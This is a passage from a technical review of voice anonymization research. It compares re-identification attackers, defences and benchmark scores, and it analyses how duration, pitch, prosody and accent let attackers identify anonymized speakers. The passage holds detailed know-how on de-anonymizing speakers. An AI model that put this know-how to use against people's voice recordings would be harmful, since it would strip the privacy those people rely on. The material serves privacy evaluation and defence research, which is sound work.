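| B3 | 27.3 | 20.5 | 21.4 | 15.7 |
| B4 | 30.3 | 19.6 | 18.1 | 13.8 |
| B5 | 34.3 | 25.5 | 27.3 | 19.2 |
| T10-2 | 40.4 | 22.5 | 8.3 | 7.0 |
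| T8-5 | 41.3 | 26.4 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| T25-1 | 42.1 | 27.8 | 29.9 | 20.8 |
| T12-5 | 42.8 | 25.6 | 27.8 | 18.9 |

Without any training on the target, DAST came within about four points of the winning attack on every system and beat it on two. With a tenth of the usual training speech from the target, it beat all earlier attackers on six of the seven systems. (Arefeen and colleagues say all seven, but the competition's winner is ahead by 0.2 points on T8-5.) An attacker therefore needs much less access to an anonymizer than the 2024 attack model assumed. Developers also can't rely on keeping a system private to protect it, because the attacker does most of the learning on other systems.

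T10-2's EER fell the most, from 40.4% to 7.0%. On the 2024 test list, that raises the share of correct matches among those an attacker announces from about one in fifteen to about two in five. Part of the cause may be that some of the eight converters resemble T10-2, as Arefeen and colleagues suggest. The mismatch between T10's training and test speech probably also contributed, since attackers who relied on that training speech prepared for a different disguise from the one in the test. Even a version of DAST trained only on ordinary speech got an EER of 34.4%, lower than that of the official attacker, which had trained on T10-2's output.

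Other teams have made such errors too. *The risks and detection of overestimated privacy protection in voice anonymisation* (2025) gives several examples from the literature in which a poorly trained attacker inflated the privacy score, by 74% in relative terms in the worst case. It also offers a tool for detecting untrustworthy scores.

T8-5 held up best, and its score barely changed between the competition and DAST. In 2024, mixing re-spoken text with voice conversion had raised its EER well above the average of its two parts. Its EER is now 25.9%, close to that average of about 24%. The extra privacy from mixing has nearly gone, and what remains probably comes from the re-spoken utterances.

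T25-1, the next best, takes its emotional delivery from another person's recording. So the two systems that held up best both discard the user's own delivery in some or all utterances. Discarding the pitch contour isn't enough, though. B4 passes on only a sequence of content codes, and its EER is now 13.8%, so those codes evidently carry more than the words.

### The 2026 benchmark

The organisers used a version of DAST without its first stage as the standard attacker in the 2026 challenge. Miao and colleagues published baseline scores with this attacker in March 2026. The organisers later corrected the scores, and *Listen to the Features* (Schneider, Zabkowski and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a challenge entry, reports the new figures. The table compares the original and corrected EERs (%) with those of 2024.

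| System | 2024 | March 2026 | 2026, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed speech | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| B2 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| B3 | 27.3 | 16.9 | 14.2 |
| B4 | 30.3 | 14.3 | 11.1 |
| B5 | 34.3 | 21.3 | 17.1 |

B2, which shifts the resonances of the voice, remains about as easy to attack as untouched speech. In 2024, B3 was in the 20% privacy category and B4 and B5 were in the 30% category. On the corrected scores, all three are in the lowest category, which starts at 10%.

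The test pairs changed along with the attacker. In 2024 the test compared women only with women and men only with men. The 2026 list keeps those pairs and adds 20,154 cross-gender ones, because a real attacker would not know whether the anonymizer had preserved the speaker's gender. If some trace of gender survives, the added pairs are easy to reject. This lowers the false-alarm rate, and therefore the EER, even if the attacker is no better at telling apart speakers of the same gender.

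However, the new pairs cannot explain most of the drop. DAST's scores in the earlier table come only from same-gender pairs, and for B3, B4 and B5 they are slightly lower than the March 2026 scores. Although the two attackers differ a little in training, and DAST's scores average the EERs for men and women instead of pooling the pairs, a stronger attacker on the old pairs is enough to produce a drop of this size.

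The correction fixed a bug in how the software normalised speaker embeddings and changed the list of pairs. It lowered EERs in the English track by about 2.5 points on average, and the organisers used the corrected scores for the final ranking. The EER of Schneider and colleagues' entry fell from 11.4% to 8.9%, so the entry no longer met the 10% minimum to qualify.

Even against a strong attacker, the EER may miss some of what leaks. *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (2026) applies a measure based on similarity rankings to the speaker embeddings, pitch and speech sounds of the 2024 systems, and finds leaks that EER-based evaluation missed.

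### Defences tested against a retrained attacker

Several groups have proposed defences since the new attacker appeared. Their scores are comparable only if the attacker could adapt to each defence, and in some experiments it could not.

The entry by Schneider and colleagues was tested against an attacker retrained on its output. It drops the idea of a pseudo-speaker. A pretrained speech model converts the recording into features that represent its content, a bottleneck rounds each feature to one of 65,536 stored codes, and a generator turns the codes into sound. During training, the same speech model extracts features from the generated sound, and the generator learns to make them match those of the original. Training does not reward it for sounding human. Automated raters gave its output 1.6 out of 5 for quality, against 4.1 for the original recordings, and the researchers describe it as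 robotic. One advantage is that nobody can use the system to impersonate someone, since it has no setting for a target voice.

The system preserved the words unusually well. Its word error rate was 2.6%, compared with 1.8% for unprocessed speech and more than 4% for every baseline. Schneider and colleagues caution that the benchmark's speech recogniser is related to the model they trained against, so the measured error rate may be too low.

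They tried to strengthen privacy by penalising any code from which a classifier could name the speaker, but this lost the words before it hid the speaker's identity. One version raised the EER from 11.4% to 19.5% (before the correction), but the recogniser made more errors than there were words in the transcript. With a gentler version, the EER was 13.7% and the recogniser got 63% of the words wrong.

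*LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a live anonymizer with a delay of about half a second. It uses a codec language model, which represents speech as a series of codes and predicts each code from the earlier ones. The model starts from three seconds of a stranger's voice and continues in that voice, guided by features that a speech recogniser extracts from the user's speech. B5 rounds off such features to remove the speaker's identity, but LiveAnon leaves them unrounded because rounding also removes emotion.

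Kim and colleagues tested LiveAnon against both generations of attacker and retrained each on its output. The EER was 32.3% against the 2024 attacker, more than ten points above the best earlier live system in their comparison, and 18.0% against the 2026 attacker. B5, the best baseline, scored 18.6% in the same tests, so LiveAnon gives nearly the same privacy and preserves emotion better, with a UAR of 44.1% against 38.5%. The features still identify people to some extent, since a simple classifier trained on them named the right speaker among 40 in 29% of cases, compared with 2.5% by chance.

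*DP-VOXLET* (2026) describes an anonymizer with a provable privacy guarantee. Its highest EER was 41.2%, measured against the 2024 attacker trained on anonymized speech. T25-1 had an EER of 42.1% against the same attacker, and DAST later halved it. The guarantee may well be sound, but the 41.2% can't be compared with scores against 2026 attackers.

### Defences whose attacker did not adapt

*Toward Complete Speaker Anonymization* (Kacprzak, Thebaud and Dehak, 2026) describes a live version of the transcribe-and-re-speak approach. Whisper transcribes short blocks of speech, another model can remove names and other personal details from the text, and a generator speaks the result in a synthetic voice with a delay of about 0.7 seconds. The EERs ranged from 44.2% to 47.7% across groups of speakers. The attacker was trained on converted speech, as in the 2026 benchmark, but according to the paper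 it was fine-tuned on anonymized speech from the 2024 challenge, so it apparently had no training on output from the system it was attacking.

The scores may hold up anyway, because the generator receives only text, so little of the speaker's voice can leak. The drawback is a WER of 11.4%, which is high partly because Whisper has to transcribe fragments. Emotion recognition is near chance. Kacprzak and colleagues compare their EERs with those of B5 and other systems under the 2024 attacker, so the comparison doesn't show how much better theirs would be under a common test.

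The highest EERs against the 2026 attacker come from a defence that changes the speaker's public recordings and leaves the anonymized speech as it is. A semi-informed attacker runs known recordings of the speaker, which may come from social media, through the same anonymizer. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (Panariello, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that users alter these recordings before posting them.

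The alteration is a faint noise that the user's software computes separately for each recording. Using knowledge of how the anonymizer works, the software adjusts the noise step by step until the anonymizer assigns a different content code to at least 95% of the slices of speech, for at most 700 adjustments. The posted recording sounds nearly the same to a listener, but when the attacker anonymizes it, the output is largely unintelligible and useless for comparison. With a moderate limit on the noise, B4's EER against the 2026 attacker rose from 14.3% to 44.5%, and B5's from 21.3% to 47.4%. With a limit a third as large, the EER was 30.6% for B4 and 37.3% for B5.

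These gains depend on what the attacker does. The verification software had trained on the normal output of B4 and B5, not on altered recordings. Panariello and colleagues also tested attacks on B4 in which the attacker knows about the noise and tries to remove it before anonymizing the recordings. Two cleaning methods lowered the EER to between 20% and 22%, still above the original 14.3% because the cleaning damaged the recordings. A third method, which uses a model trained on speech with this kind of interference, almost completely undid the defence at every limited noise level. Stronger noise is not an easy solution because it can make the speech harder to recognise. With no limit on the noise, the benchmark's speech recogniser got 30% of the words wrong in the recordings altered to protect B4 users, although a different recogniser got only 7% wrong.

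Panariello and colleagues acknowledge that they exploit privacy overestimation, the same weakness that makes a badly trained attacker's EER misleading. The released speech still contains every trace of the speaker that it had before. The defence works only if the attacker has no clean sample of the person's voice. An old voicemail, or a video posted before the person adopted the defence, would be enough to restore the original attack.

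## Pitch and timing as identifying features

Orange's two entries in the 2024 challenge differed in whether they copied the user's pitch and timing, and their EERs were 13 points apart. The two systems that best resisted later attackers discarded the user's delivery for some or all utterances. Both results suggest that prosody identifies people, but neither shows which part of it does. Newer experiments isolate pitch or timing, or remove both while keeping the rest of the system the same.

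### How a system copies someone's delivery

A pitch contour is how the voice's pitch, or the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, changes over a sentence. A phone is a single speech sound, such as the "s" in "sun", and its duration is how long the speaker holds it. Energy is the strength of the sound, which listeners hear roughly as loudness.

Some anonymizers work from a transcript. Software marks where each phone starts and ends in the original recording, then measures its length, average pitch and average energy. A speech synthesiser normally predicts these values from the text. An anonymizer that keeps prosody replaces the predictions with the measured values, so the new voice has the original speaker's intonation and timing. Systems such as B5 need no transcript. They feed the pitch contour to the synthesiser and keep the slices of speech in their original order, which preserves the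 timing.

Many systems remove the speaker's average pitch before applying the pitch contour to a new voice. Suppose a man's pitch averages 120 Hz and rises to 150 Hz on a word he stresses. Dividing by his average gives 1.25, so a new voice that averages 200 Hz will rise to 250 Hz on the same word. This removes his low pitch, but if he always stresses words by raising his pitch 25%, that habit remains in the new voice.

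### One system with and without the speaker's prosody

The multilingual track of the 2026 challenge has two baselines, BM2 and BM3, that differ almost only in how they handle prosody. Both extend B3 to French, Spanish, English and German, and they share a speech recogniser, a synthesiser and a method of creating artificial voices. BM2 measures the pitch, energy and duration of each phone, alters the pitch and energy, and passes all three to the synthesiser. In BM3, the synthesiser predicts these values from the transcript instead.

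Miao and colleagues tested both systems on audiobook recordings, with an attacker fine-tuned on each system's output in each language. The table shows their results on the evaluation recordings.

| Language | BM2 EER (%) | BM3 EER (%) | BM2 WER (%) | BM3 WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 16.6 | 46.5 | 44.2 | 22.5 |
| Spanish | 10.0 | 45.7 | 34.1 | 16.3 |
| English | 8.5 | 22.7 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
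| German | 12.1 | 47.3 | 32.4 | 31.3 |
| Published average | 11.8 | 40.5 | 31.0 | 22.0 |

(The published WER averages are not the plain means of the four languages, which would be 32.0% and 20.9%. BM3 is clearly better either way.)

Removing the speaker's prosody raised the EER by 30 to 36 points in French, Spanish and German and by 14 in English. These scores predate the correction to the benchmark, but a change of about 2.5 points, as in the English track, would not change the overall pattern. Attackers identify BM2's speakers more easily even though its speech is the harder of the two to understand, so clearer words can't explain the difference.

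The comparison changes pitch, energy and duration all at once, so it can't show which of them matters most. It is also limited because BM2 has already distorted the pitch and energy. Only the durations reach the output intact, and they probably account for much of the leak.

The prosody BM2 keeps barely helps it preserve emotion. Its UAR is 29.0%, compared with 24.8% for BM3, 78.9% for unprocessed speech and 25% for guessing. BM2 and BM3 are less than a percentage point apart on the development recordings. Gaznepoğlu and Peters (2025), in *Why disentanglement-based speaker anonymization systems fail at preserving emotions?*, list possible reasons for such losses. The component that produces the final sound may have too narrow a range, the speaker embedding that the system replaces may have carried some of the emotion, or the system may remove too much from the remaining features. BM2's distortion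 of pitch and energy may also contribute.

### Why English stays identifiable

BM3's synthesiser receives only text and an artificial voice, so little apart from the words should identify the English readers. The words can identify audiobook readers because each tends to read different books. In *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation*, Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2026) transcribed and re-spoke English audiobooks, and their attacker still reached an EER of 34.8%.

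But words alone don't explain why English differs from the other languages. The French, Spanish and German recordings come from the same volunteer audiobook project, yet their EERs are close to chance. Transcription errors don't explain the difference either, because the Spanish WER is less than three points above the English one.

The attacker's training may partly explain the near-chance scores in the other languages. Before adapting to each language, the attacker had trained only on converted speech from English audiobook readers. Vocabulary survives conversion, so it has probably learned to use English words far better than French ones. Pretraining an attacker on French audiobooks would test this explanation.

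### Identifying people from timing

Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2024), in *Analysis of Speech Temporal Dynamics in the Context of Speaker Verification*, tested how far durations identify a speaker without any other information about the sound. They averaged the length of each phone for 2,338 audiobook readers and compared readers two at a time:

distance = 1 − (1/N) · Σ min(μ₁/μ₂, μ₂/μ₁)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the two readers' average lengths for the same phone, and the sum runs over all N phones. If one reader's "s" averages 90 milliseconds and the other's averages 120, that phone adds 0.75 to the sum. Two readers with the same average for every phone have a distance of 0.

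With one utterance from each reader, the equal error rate (EER) was about 39%, so the method barely worked, but with sixty it fell to 2.5%. Some people read faster than others, and overall speech rate alone gave an EER of 11.8% with sixty utterances. But when the researchers adjusted every recording to the same average pace, the EER was still only 2.0% to 3.8%, depending on how finely they classified the phones. The method therefore identifies readers mostly by which sounds they stretch relative to the rest. This also explains why the Johns Hopkins team gained almost nothing in 2024 by speeding up or slowing down whole recordings.

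The same comparison gave an EER of 7.0% on speech from B3, which keeps the original durations, and 26.3% on speech from a system that transcribes and re-speaks. The readers and books were the same, so the 19-point difference is a fair estimate of how much the readers' own timing helps identify them. The researchers suspect that the comparison did better than chance on the re-spoken speech because of the content of the books.

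The same team, Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2025), trained a neural network for the task in *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems*. They represent each phone as a row of 336 numbers, one for each class of phone. All are zero except the one for the phone's own class, which gives the phone's duration. The network's only input is these rows, so it has no access to pitch or timbre. The table gives its EERs (%) on test recordings, next to those of a semi-informed attacker that uses the full audio. Each column heading gives the number of utterances on each side of the comparison.

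| Attacker and material | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durations, unprocessed speech | 24.2 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Durations, B3 output | 30.0 | 10.4 | 3.9 |
| Full sound, B3 output | 22.9 | 5.4 | 2.0 |

The duration attacker trained only on ordinary speech, yet with eight utterances it came within two points of an attacker trained on B3's output. One such model could attack any anonymizer that leaves durations unchanged. The attacker tested here had the advantage of exact transcripts, whereas a real attacker would have to rely on a speech recogniser.

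The main objection is that the rows also reveal which phones the reader said, and therefore roughly which words. Franzreb and colleagues tested this by setting every duration to 1 and retraining. On unprocessed audiobooks, the EER rose from 23.7% with durations to 30.4% without them. On recorded conversations, it rose from 39.0% to 42.1%, though that attacker had trained only on audiobooks. So durations help, but a large part of the network's performance on audiobooks could come from the text.

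Changing the durations themselves avoids this problem, since the words stay the same. Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Private kNN-VC*, started from nearest-neighbour voice conversion, the method behind T8-2, which had an EER of 10.4%. They trained a small model on one reader's speech to predict how long each phone should last, then blended its predictions with the user's real durations. Giving the predictions a weight of 30% raised the EER to 15%, and using the predictions alone raised it to 22.5%. With a weight of 70%, emotion recognition fell from 50% to 43%.

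Those EERs may be too high, because the system always chose a target voice of the user's own gender, which raises the 2024 attacker's error rate. In another experiment, the researchers limited the system to eight versions of each phone, which brought the EER to 49.6%. When they chose target voices at random, it fell to 18.3%. Splitting the targets into two mixed-gender groups, one for female users and one for male users, brought it back to about 49%, so the increase comes from having two separate sets of voices, not from gender. *Improving the Speaker Anonymization Evaluation's Robustness to Target Speakers with Adversarial Learning* (2025) also treats the high same-gender scores as overestimates.

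With random targets, replacing the durations raised the EER from 18.3% to 29.4%, so timing still had an effect in the better test. It also lowered the UAR by four points and raised the WER from 4.8% to 7.3%. Replacing durations also removes style that a style-without-identity rule is meant to allow, such as a grandfather's habit of drawing out certain vowels. A synthesiser that predicts durations from text will give him the timing of the speakers it was trained on.

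### Identifying people from pitch

In *Reducing Speaker Residual by Considering Pinhole Effect in Voice Anonymization*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify speakers from one feature at a time. It was right 78.7% of the time using only the pitch contour and 94.3% of the time using a spectrogram. The paper doesn't give the number of candidate speakers, so the comparison between features is more informative than either percentage. The contour still included the speaker's pitch level, so the result doesn't show how much of the 78.7% comes from the level and how much from the melody.

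Changing a speaker's average pitch offers little protection by itself. Ulgen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DiffAnon*, describe an anonymizer that preserves the user's prosody. Shifting each recording's average pitch first raised the equal error rate (EER) against a semi-informed attacker only from 14.5% to 14.7%, so the attacker must have been using other features.

A crude comparison of pitch reveals much less about who is speaking. *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* compares speakers by how often their voices hit each pitch. This gave some indication of identity on unprocessed speech, but mostly failed after anonymization by any of seven systems. The result doesn't conflict with those from trained attackers, because the method ignores melody and its counts are distorted when an anonymizer shifts the pitch range. Attackers can also combine pitch with other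 evidence. *PPX-Anon*, an entry in the 2024 attacker competition, merges pitch and prosody features with speaker embeddings. Accent cues also survive anonymization, according to *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (2026).

### Can a system keep the expression and lose the speaker?

Some researchers think that a cleaned-up version of someone's prosody can carry the expression without the identity. "Prosody is not identity", a 2023 paper by Sarina Meyer and colleagues, describes a system that copies the duration, pitch and energy of each phone and can also shift each pitch and energy value by a random percentage. Franzreb and colleagues note that it achieved perfect privacy in the 2022 challenge's test even with the original prosody. The 2022 attacker was probably too weak to find the leak, since B3, which works in much the same way with random scaling, had an EER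 of only 27.3% in 2024 and 14.2% against the 2026 attacker.

Smoothing the pitch contour doesn't seem to remove the speaker's identity either. T12-5, which is B5 with smoothed pitch, had an equal error rate of 18.9% against DAST, about the same as B5's 19.2%.

*Your Voice Cloning System is Secretly a Voice Anonymizer* (Muletta, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest claim. It proposes using XTTSv2, a voice-cloning model, as an anonymizer without retraining, arguing that the model preserves prosody independently of who is speaking. The reported EER is about 49% across seven European languages. However, the headline results cover privacy, intelligibility and sound quality, which don't show how much of the speaker's prosody reached the output, and a system that dropped most of it would also have an EER near 49%.

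DiffAnon tests the idea more directly because it can vary how much of the user's prosody it preserves. It generates speech from content codes, a substitute voice and a description of the user's prosody that leaves out their pitch level. At each step it makes one prediction with the prosody description and one without, and a setting controls how far the output moves from the second towards the first. Ulgen and colleagues obtained the results below on the 2024 test recordings. Pitch correlation measures how closely the new pitch contour follows the original.

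| Prosody setting | EER, lazy-informed (%) | EER, semi-informed (%) | UAR (%) | Pitch correlation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 33.1 | 14.5 | 50.8 | 75.6 |
| Half | 36.4 | 17.2 | 48.9 | 68.2 |
| None | 42.4 | 20.7 | 45.2 | 62.5 |

Turning the dial down raises privacy against the stronger attacker by about six points and lowers emotion recognition by about six points, so prosody carries some identity even without the pitch level. Ulgen and colleagues conclude that prosody is a principal driver of the trade-off, but the EER is still only 20.7% with the dial at zero, which means that most of the leak comes from elsewhere. Duration is a likely source, since the dial does not control it and the content codes follow the original recording slice by slice. The researchers name duration as the next thing to control.

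In *Preserving Prosody in Speaker Anonymization*, Everson and Ostendorf (2026) tested whether listeners could still recognize meaning conveyed by prosody after speech was anonymized. Their system transcribes the speech and resynthesizes it using prosody features trained to leave out the speaker's identity. They recorded sentences whose meaning depends on delivery, such as "Julia gave me the flowers" with the stress on "Julia" or on "me", and removed the punctuation. Seventeen listeners, mostly linguistics students, matched the anonymized versions to the intended meaning 94.3% of the time. The listeners also rated the speech as more natural than a version without prosody features, except for questions.

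The privacy results depend on where the features enter the synthesiser. Its first stage turns text into a sequence of sound codes, and its second turns those codes into a detailed picture of the sound.

| Prosody features used in | EER (%) | Pitch correlation | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 43.3 | 0.86 | 2.96 |
| Second stage only | 43.2 | 0.89 | 2.59 |
| First stage only | 19.2 | 0.93 | 3.77 |
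| Both stages | 18.0 | 0.92 | 3.78 |

Giving the prosody features to the first stage lowers the EER by about 24 points, probably because that stage also decides how long each sound lasts. Using them only in the second stage doesn't measurably lower it. But the pitch correlation is already 0.86 without any prosody features, since the words largely determine where pitch rises and falls, and using the features in the second stage raises it by only 0.03. The listeners' 94.3% therefore may not hold for the more private version. These EERs also come from an attacker that had not retrained on the system's output, so a semi-informed attacker would probably lower the 18.0% further.

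The best evidence that expression can be separated from identity comes from the same paper as the pitch probe. Liu and colleagues compared a system like B5, which passes on the raw pitch contour, with one that replaces the contour with features from a learned prosody module. With the same method of choosing substitute voices, the module improved both the EER, from 33.4% to 42.1%, and the UAR, from 46.6% to 53.3%. The classifier correctly identified speakers 78.7% of the time from raw pitch, but only 36.9% of the time from the module's features.

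They then fine-tuned the system to remove more of the speaker. During this training every recording comes out in the same substitute voice, so any remaining difference between speakers must be a leak. A speaker encoder turns the outputs into embeddings, and the training minimises the ratio

spread between speakers ÷ spread within each speaker

Recordings by the same person still cluster together when the ratio is high, but not when it is low. Fine-tuning cut the classifier's accuracy on the prosody features from 36.9% to 9.3%, a drop of 27.6 points (the paper's table incorrectly gives 37.6). The EER rose from 42.1% to 46.6%, and the UAR hardly changed.

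These results show that a system can remove much of the speaker information from prosody features without losing the four emotions that the benchmark measures. They are weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could recover. The EERs come from the 2024 evaluation, and B5's EER has since halved against better attackers. The fine-tuning also removes only what one speaker encoder can detect, and that encoder shares its architecture with the classifier and the 2024 attacker. The 2026 attacker adds WavLM features, which identified speakers in B5's output that the older network had missed, and they could do the same here.

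## Accent and other group traits that survive anonymization

Accent poses a different problem from pitch and timing for a rule that allows copying style but not identity. Copying an accent rules out everyone who speaks differently as the original speaker, though it looks harmless because millions of people may share that accent.

A bit is the amount of information that halves the number of candidates. Suppose 1,300 people could have made a recording, and they have 13 equally common accents. Knowing the accent leaves 100 candidates, so it provides log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits. Singling out one person among 1,300 takes 10.3 bits, so accent supplies a little over a third of what an attacker needs. Real accents are not equally common, which lowers the average below 3.7 bits but makes rare accents more revealing. If only two of the 1,300 people sound Scottish, a Scottish accent provides 9.3 bits.

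Each additional trait narrows the pool of possible speakers further. If half of the 100 remaining candidates are women, knowing the speaker's sex leaves 50. Knowing which of three equally common age groups the speaker belongs to then leaves about 17, and knowing which of six equally common professions the speaker has leaves about three. The pool shrinks less when traits are correlated, as age and profession are.

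### Matching speakers without their timbre

Researchers at Orange and the French research institute EURECOM measured how much of this information gets through in *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation*. They took the seven systems from the 2024 attacker competition, plus a modified B4 called B4*, and tried to match speakers using three kinds of embedding:

- The timbral embedding comes from the 2024 benchmark's verification network, trained on ordinary speech.
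- The non-timbral embedding comes from the speech model WavLM. Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues, in *The influence of non-timbral cues in voice anonymisation and evaluation*, describe how they trained it on more than a million celebrity recordings, after a converter had given each one the voice of one of 99 other people. As in DAST's training, the converted recordings kept their original speakers' labels, so the network learned to rely mainly on rhythm, intonation and accent.
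- The accent embedding comes from GenAID, an accent classifier trained to ignore who is speaking.

The table gives EERs (%) on the 2024 audiobook test for a lazy-informed attacker, who anonymizes the known recordings but does not retrain the software.

| System | Timbral | Non-timbral | Accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 45.7 | 34.7 | 44.1 |
| B4 | 49.5 | 32.0 | 44.2 |
| B4* | 49.8 | 38.6 | 44.4 |
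| B5 | 48.7 | 42.0 | 48.3 |
| T8-5 | 48.2 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| T10-2 | 35.9 | 22.1 | 38.6 |
| T12-5 | 51.1 | 43.2 | 47.1 |
| T25-1 | 49.5 | 44.1 | 47.8 |

The timbral embedding recognizes speakers better on unprotected speech, with an EER of 4.6% against 7.8% for the non-timbral embedding. After anonymization, the non-timbral embedding has the lower EER on every system, by 5 to 18 points. B4 looks perfectly private when tested with the timbral embedding.

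WavLM is also a stronger network than the benchmark's, which could explain part of the gap. To check this, Bakari and colleagues trained WavLM on the same celebrity recordings without converting them. Its EER on B4 was 44.5%, against 32.0% for the version trained on converted speech, so most of the gain came from learning to ignore timbre. When they retrained both versions on B4's output, the EERs were nearly equal (14.5% and 14.8%), so a semi-informed attacker apparently learns the same features without first being trained to ignore timbre.

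The researchers acknowledge that some timbre may survive the voice converter, and that they cannot say how much rhythm, intonation and accent each contribute. Accent seems to contribute the least in this test, since the accent embedding's EERs are mostly within six points of chance. That may be because the audiobook readers, probably mostly American, differ little in accent. A group with more varied accents would be a fairer test.

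*Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* suggests that the known recordings in T10-2's data still have the speakers' own voices. If so, T10-2's scores in the table come from comparing anonymized speech with nearly unprotected speech. In the paper's test that pooled the known and test recordings, retrained software picked the right speaker out of 40 in 69% of cases for T10-2, compared with 5% to 13% for the other six systems. Unprotected recordings in the pool may have inflated the 69% figure.

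### Which accents survive

The Orange and EURECOM team also ran the baselines on recordings in 13 English accents, with ten speakers per accent, and used GenAID to identify each accent. GenAID identified the accent correctly in 57% of the original recordings, 28% after anonymization with B4, 10% with B3 and 7.7% with B5, which is chance level for 13 accents.

A classifier may fail to name an accent that is still there in altered form, so the team also tested whether software could tell that two recordings shared an accent. The EER was 48.5% when the software compared original recordings with B4's output, but 38.8% when both recordings had gone through B4. B4 seems to alter each accent consistently, so people who sounded alike before still sound alike afterwards. For B5, the EER stayed at about 50%.

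Even B5's result may not hold against a classifier trained on its output. In *VoxGuard*, Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on embeddings of B5's speech and reported near-perfect recovery of accent and gender. But they gave no figures, and they chose the substitute voices by gender and accent, so the classifiers may have recognised the substitute's traits instead of the user's.

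To fix B4, the team built B4*, which replaces the component that turns B4's codes into sound with one that also receives the transcript's letters. This pushes pronunciation towards a standard form. GenAID's accuracy fell from 28% to 18%, and the accent-matching EER rose from 38.8% to 43.4%. The non-timbral embedding also became worse at matching speakers, with its EER rising from 32.0% to 38.6%. The paper's headline figure, a 68% cut in accent recognition, is relative to unprotected speech. Relative to B4, the cut is about a third. Because B4* changes both the component and its input, the experiment does not show which change helped.

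Anonymization affected some accents more than others. After B4, GenAID still recognised the accent in 62% of English-accented recordings (down from 78%), but in only 21% of South Asian ones (down from 88%) and 2% of Malaysian ones (down from 15%). Recognition of American accents rose from 20% to 46%. The researchers consider these differences a fairness problem and attribute some of them to training data that was mostly American speech.

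These percentages can mislead, however. After B5, GenAID recognised 56% of Canadian recordings but none from eight of the 13 groups. If a system makes nearly everyone sound North American, a classifier will often label recordings "Canadian" and be right about the Canadians by default. An attacker would learn little about any particular speaker from that label.

Re-identification rates for each accent are better evidence of unequal protection. In *VoxAnon*, Dufour, Magron and Rouvier (2026) built a test from celebrity interviews with equal numbers of speakers in four accent groups, and trained attackers on a similarly balanced set of 1,000 speakers. The table gives the EERs (%) for the type of attacker used in the 2026 benchmark, retrained on each system's output.

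| System | American | English | Indian | Australian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 27.1 | 30.8 | 26.8 | 25.8 |
| B4 | 14.6 | 23.9 | 15.8 | 19.3 |
| B5 | 25.4 | 34.6 | 27.5 | 29.2 |

After B4, American speakers were the easiest to re-identify for all four kinds of attacker that Dufour and colleagues tried. English speakers were the hardest to re-identify for the attacker in the table, although GenAID recognised their accent more often than any other after B4. A surviving accent therefore does not by itself make a speaker easy to re-identify. Each group had only 12 or 13 test speakers, so a few distinctive voices could shift these numbers. The mix of accents in the test also affected the results. When the researchers halved the number of Indian-accented speakers, that group was the easiest to re-identify in more than half of the combinations of attacker and anonymizer, which rarely happened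 in the balanced test.

### Matching profiles instead of voices

An attacker can also try to identify a speaker from a list of traits alone. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia, 2026) applies this approach to 72 celebrities, using gender, three age groups, 29 accents (with nationality as a proxy) and six professions. Based on their true traits, 39% had a combination that nobody else in the group had.

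Classifiers trained on ordinary speech guessed a speaker's traits from a single unprotected recording, getting gender right 99% of the time, age 76%, accent 64% and profession 53%. To identify a speaker, the attacker guesses the four traits, looks for known speakers with the same four, and picks one at random if there are several. The attacker builds the known speakers' profiles either from their true traits or by running the same classifiers on their recordings.

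The attack identified the right person 28% of the time using true profiles and 33% using profiles guessed by classifiers. Choosing at random would succeed 1.4% of the time. Guessed profiles work better because the classifiers make consistent mistakes. If they always label a particular 30-year-old as much older, that wrong label still matches from one sample of the person to the next.

Anonymization made the classifiers much less accurate. After B5, they identified gender correctly 53% of the time and accent 49% of the time, compared with 55% and 39% for random guessing in proportion to group size. When the attack used guessed profiles, its reported success fell to 18% for B3 and B5 but only to 29% for B4. When it used true profiles, its success rose to 38% for B3 and 42% for B5, higher than for unprotected speech.

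Those last two figures cannot be right as the paper defines them. Matching a true profile requires four correct guesses, and the classifiers got the age right for only 36% of B5's recordings and the profession for only 26% of B3's. Perhaps Rahman and colleagues left out speakers whose guessed profile matched nobody, in which case their other success rates are also too high. The result for unprotected speech is more plausible and shows that four rough guesses can identify someone in a small group. The method would do little on its own in a city, because the four traits have at most 1,044 combinations, which leaves an average of nearly a thousand people per combination in a population of a million.

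The US standards agency NIST has proposed a single score for this kind of leakage. Seo, Aulov and Phillips (2025), in *Measuring Soft Biometric Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems*, use "soft biometric" for a trait such as sex, age or dialect that describes a person without being unique to them. Their score is

score = 0.4 · P_attr + 0.4 · P_assoc + 0.2 · P_subgroup

and runs from 0 to 1, where higher means less leakage. P_attr depends on how well ready-made classifiers guess the traits from anonymized speech. Seo and colleagues measure this by the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a recording with the trait above one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition. P_assoc falls as the classifiers' answers carry more information about the true traits. P_subgroup combines the protection of the worst-protected group, such as older men, with a measure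 of how even protection is across groups.

VOXLET, which scored worst of the five systems, had an AUC of 0.721 for sex and 0.589 for age. Rescaled so that guessing is 0 and perfect recognition is 1, these become 0.442 and 0.178, which average 0.31. Subtracting this from 1 gives a P_attr of 0.69. Combined with a P_assoc of 0.950 and a P_subgroup of 0.332, the total is 0.72. PHORTRESS, the best system, had AUCs of almost exactly 0.5 and scored 0.90.

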